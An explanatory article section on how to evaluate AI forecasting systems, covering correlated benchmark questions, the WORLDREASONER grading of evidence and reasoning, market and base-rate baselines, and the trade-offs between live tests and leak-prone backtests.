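Some people gamble in forecasting contests. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning overall. They have no evidence that language models gamble on purpose, but among hundreds of systems, some will lean towards the right scenario by chance, and those will reach the top of a leaderboard.

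Shared causes also mean that a benchmark contains fewer independent tests than questions. If the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another, their average is only as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.1, that is about nine. Comparing two forecasters on the same questions removes some of the shared error, but not the part that arises because they bet on different scenarios.

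This problem probably affects the three tests to different degrees. Entrants may have to answer the same ForecastBench dataset question for up to eight dates, and in an early set of 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflict. Metaculus covers a wider range of subjects, but all its questions come from the same few months. Metaculus's margins of error and Dominus's analysis both assume that the questions are independent, so both probably understate the uncertainty.

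Adding questions about the same election would not help much. Testers can group questions that depend on the same event and count each group as one test when calculating the margin of error. They can also repeat the evaluation over several periods, as Paleka and colleagues recommend, because a gambler is unlikely to win every time. Cassi's place near the top of several tests is therefore better evidence of skill than first place in any one of them.

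### Grading the evidence and the reasoning

A tester who sees only the final probability cannot tell a lucky guess from a well-supported forecast. For WORLDREASONER, Chi and colleagues therefore graded three things:

- **Outcome:** whether the agent gave the right answer, along with its Brier score.
- **Evidence:** the share of the agent's sources that also appear in a collection of relevant articles assembled after the event.
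- **Reasoning:** how many of the five most important events leading to the outcome appear in the agent's diagram of causes, with a date within seven days of the correct one.

WORLDREASONER is a backtest with 345 questions. Its main comparison uses 120 of them, minus those that opened before a model's cutoff. Using only memory and reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of all 120 correctly. Its accuracy was 52.7% without the questions that opened before its cutoff.

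These figures imply that GPT-5.4 was right on about 83% of the 65 excluded questions. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised facts. That is probably partly right, but the excluded questions may also have been easier. GPT-4o could serve as a check, because its October 2023 cutoff came before nearly all the questions opened. If it also did much better on those 65 than on the rest, memory could not explain the whole difference.

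Access to news from before the simulated date raised average accuracy across the six models from 58.7% to 68.8%. Asking the agents to draw a diagram of causes as well lowered it to 64.4%. With the diagram, 62.6% of the sources behind correct forecasts were relevant, compared with 48.0% behind incorrect ones. Without it, the figures were 63.7% and 61.5%, so an agent can evidently find good sources and still reach the wrong answer.

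The reasoning grade is harder to interpret. Agents with search named only 9.8% of the important events on average. The reference list can include events from after the simulated date, so an agent may lose credit for failing to predict them. An agent also gets no credit for sound reasoning about something that was likely but did not happen. Language models built the reference lists, and people who checked 492 of the events accepted 68% and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that did not support the event. The evidence and reasoning grades are useful for finding out why an agent fails, but they are too rough to establish that a correct forecast came from good reasoning.

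### When base rates and market prices are fair tools

Human forecasters use base rates and market prices, so using them is not cheating. One superforecaster in the ForecastBench study wrote that the market's 36% was "about right". In a Metaculus survey of bot developers, 40% of those with the 15 best bots reported calculating base rates rigorously, compared with 7% in the bottom half. Market prices tend to be good forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, with some bias in important areas.

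For someone who only wants accurate probabilities, a system that finds and repeats the best available price is useful. The problem arises when a tester takes its score as evidence that the system can work out something the crowd has not. That requires a comparison with what the simple methods would have scored on the same questions:

1. the base rate, calculated only from earlier data
2. the market price at the moment of the forecast.

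In the central bank example, a system that scores 0.12 has 52% less error than a coin toss, but only 25% less than a forecast based on the base rate alone. The second figure is a better measure of the system's ability to predict individual decisions. If the market scored 0.11 on the same meetings, the system would have shown no advantage over it.

A system can add information even if it is less accurate than the market. Testers can check by averaging its forecast with the market price and seeing whether the average is more accurate than the price alone. They must also run this check on new questions, because weights chosen after the outcomes are known can fit those outcomes by chance.

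Good Judgment describes a Financial Times backtest in which an AI system did about as well as the market at forecasting US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. According to the system's explanation for one decision, it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment adds that superforecasters beat the market in September 2025 by giving a rate cut a 100% probability when the market was in the low 90s. But when an event happens, the Brier scores of a 92% forecast and a 100% forecast differ by only 0.0064, so it takes many such decisions to show that a forecaster is better than the market and not just more confident.

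Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the past market prices and using the comparison with the crowd as the main measure. No system then gains an advantage by finding the prices, and the comparison shows only what each system adds to them. This works only for questions with an active market, so testers would still need base rates for the rest.

### Waiting for the answers

Live tests take time. A new system has to wait 50 days to join ForecastBench's main leaderboard, although first results on dataset questions come after about ten days. Wilson published the results of Metaculus's summer season on 1 December, three months after OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra. Nobody can score the question about a human on Mars until 2030 unless someone gets there sooner. Testers who want quick results have to rely on questions that resolve soon.

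Live tests are also hard to repeat. After changing a system, a developer cannot retest it live on last month's questions, because the answers are now public. If the new version scores higher on next month's questions, either the system got better or the questions got easier. In a backtest, the developer can run both versions on the same questions in an afternoon, and frozen web collections give both versions access to the same evidence.

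But backtests have repeatedly produced claims that did not hold up well. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety announced a superhuman forecaster after a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions. Its Brier score was 0.0934, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd, a lead so small that a few leaked answers could have produced it. According to Metaculus, the system beat the crowd only after a statistical adjustment that the crowd's forecasts did not receive, and an informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result.

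Backtests are still a good way to choose between two designs, since a leak that helps both equally does not change which one scores higher. Mantic, a forecasting company, uses them to develop a system that has ranked highly in live Metaculus tournaments. Showing that a system matches or beats people requires a live test, in which both answer the same questions at the same time. Testers can also archive the live forecasts, as ForecastBench does. One estimate of leakage in GPT-5.5's backtest scores used that archive as its leak-free comparison.
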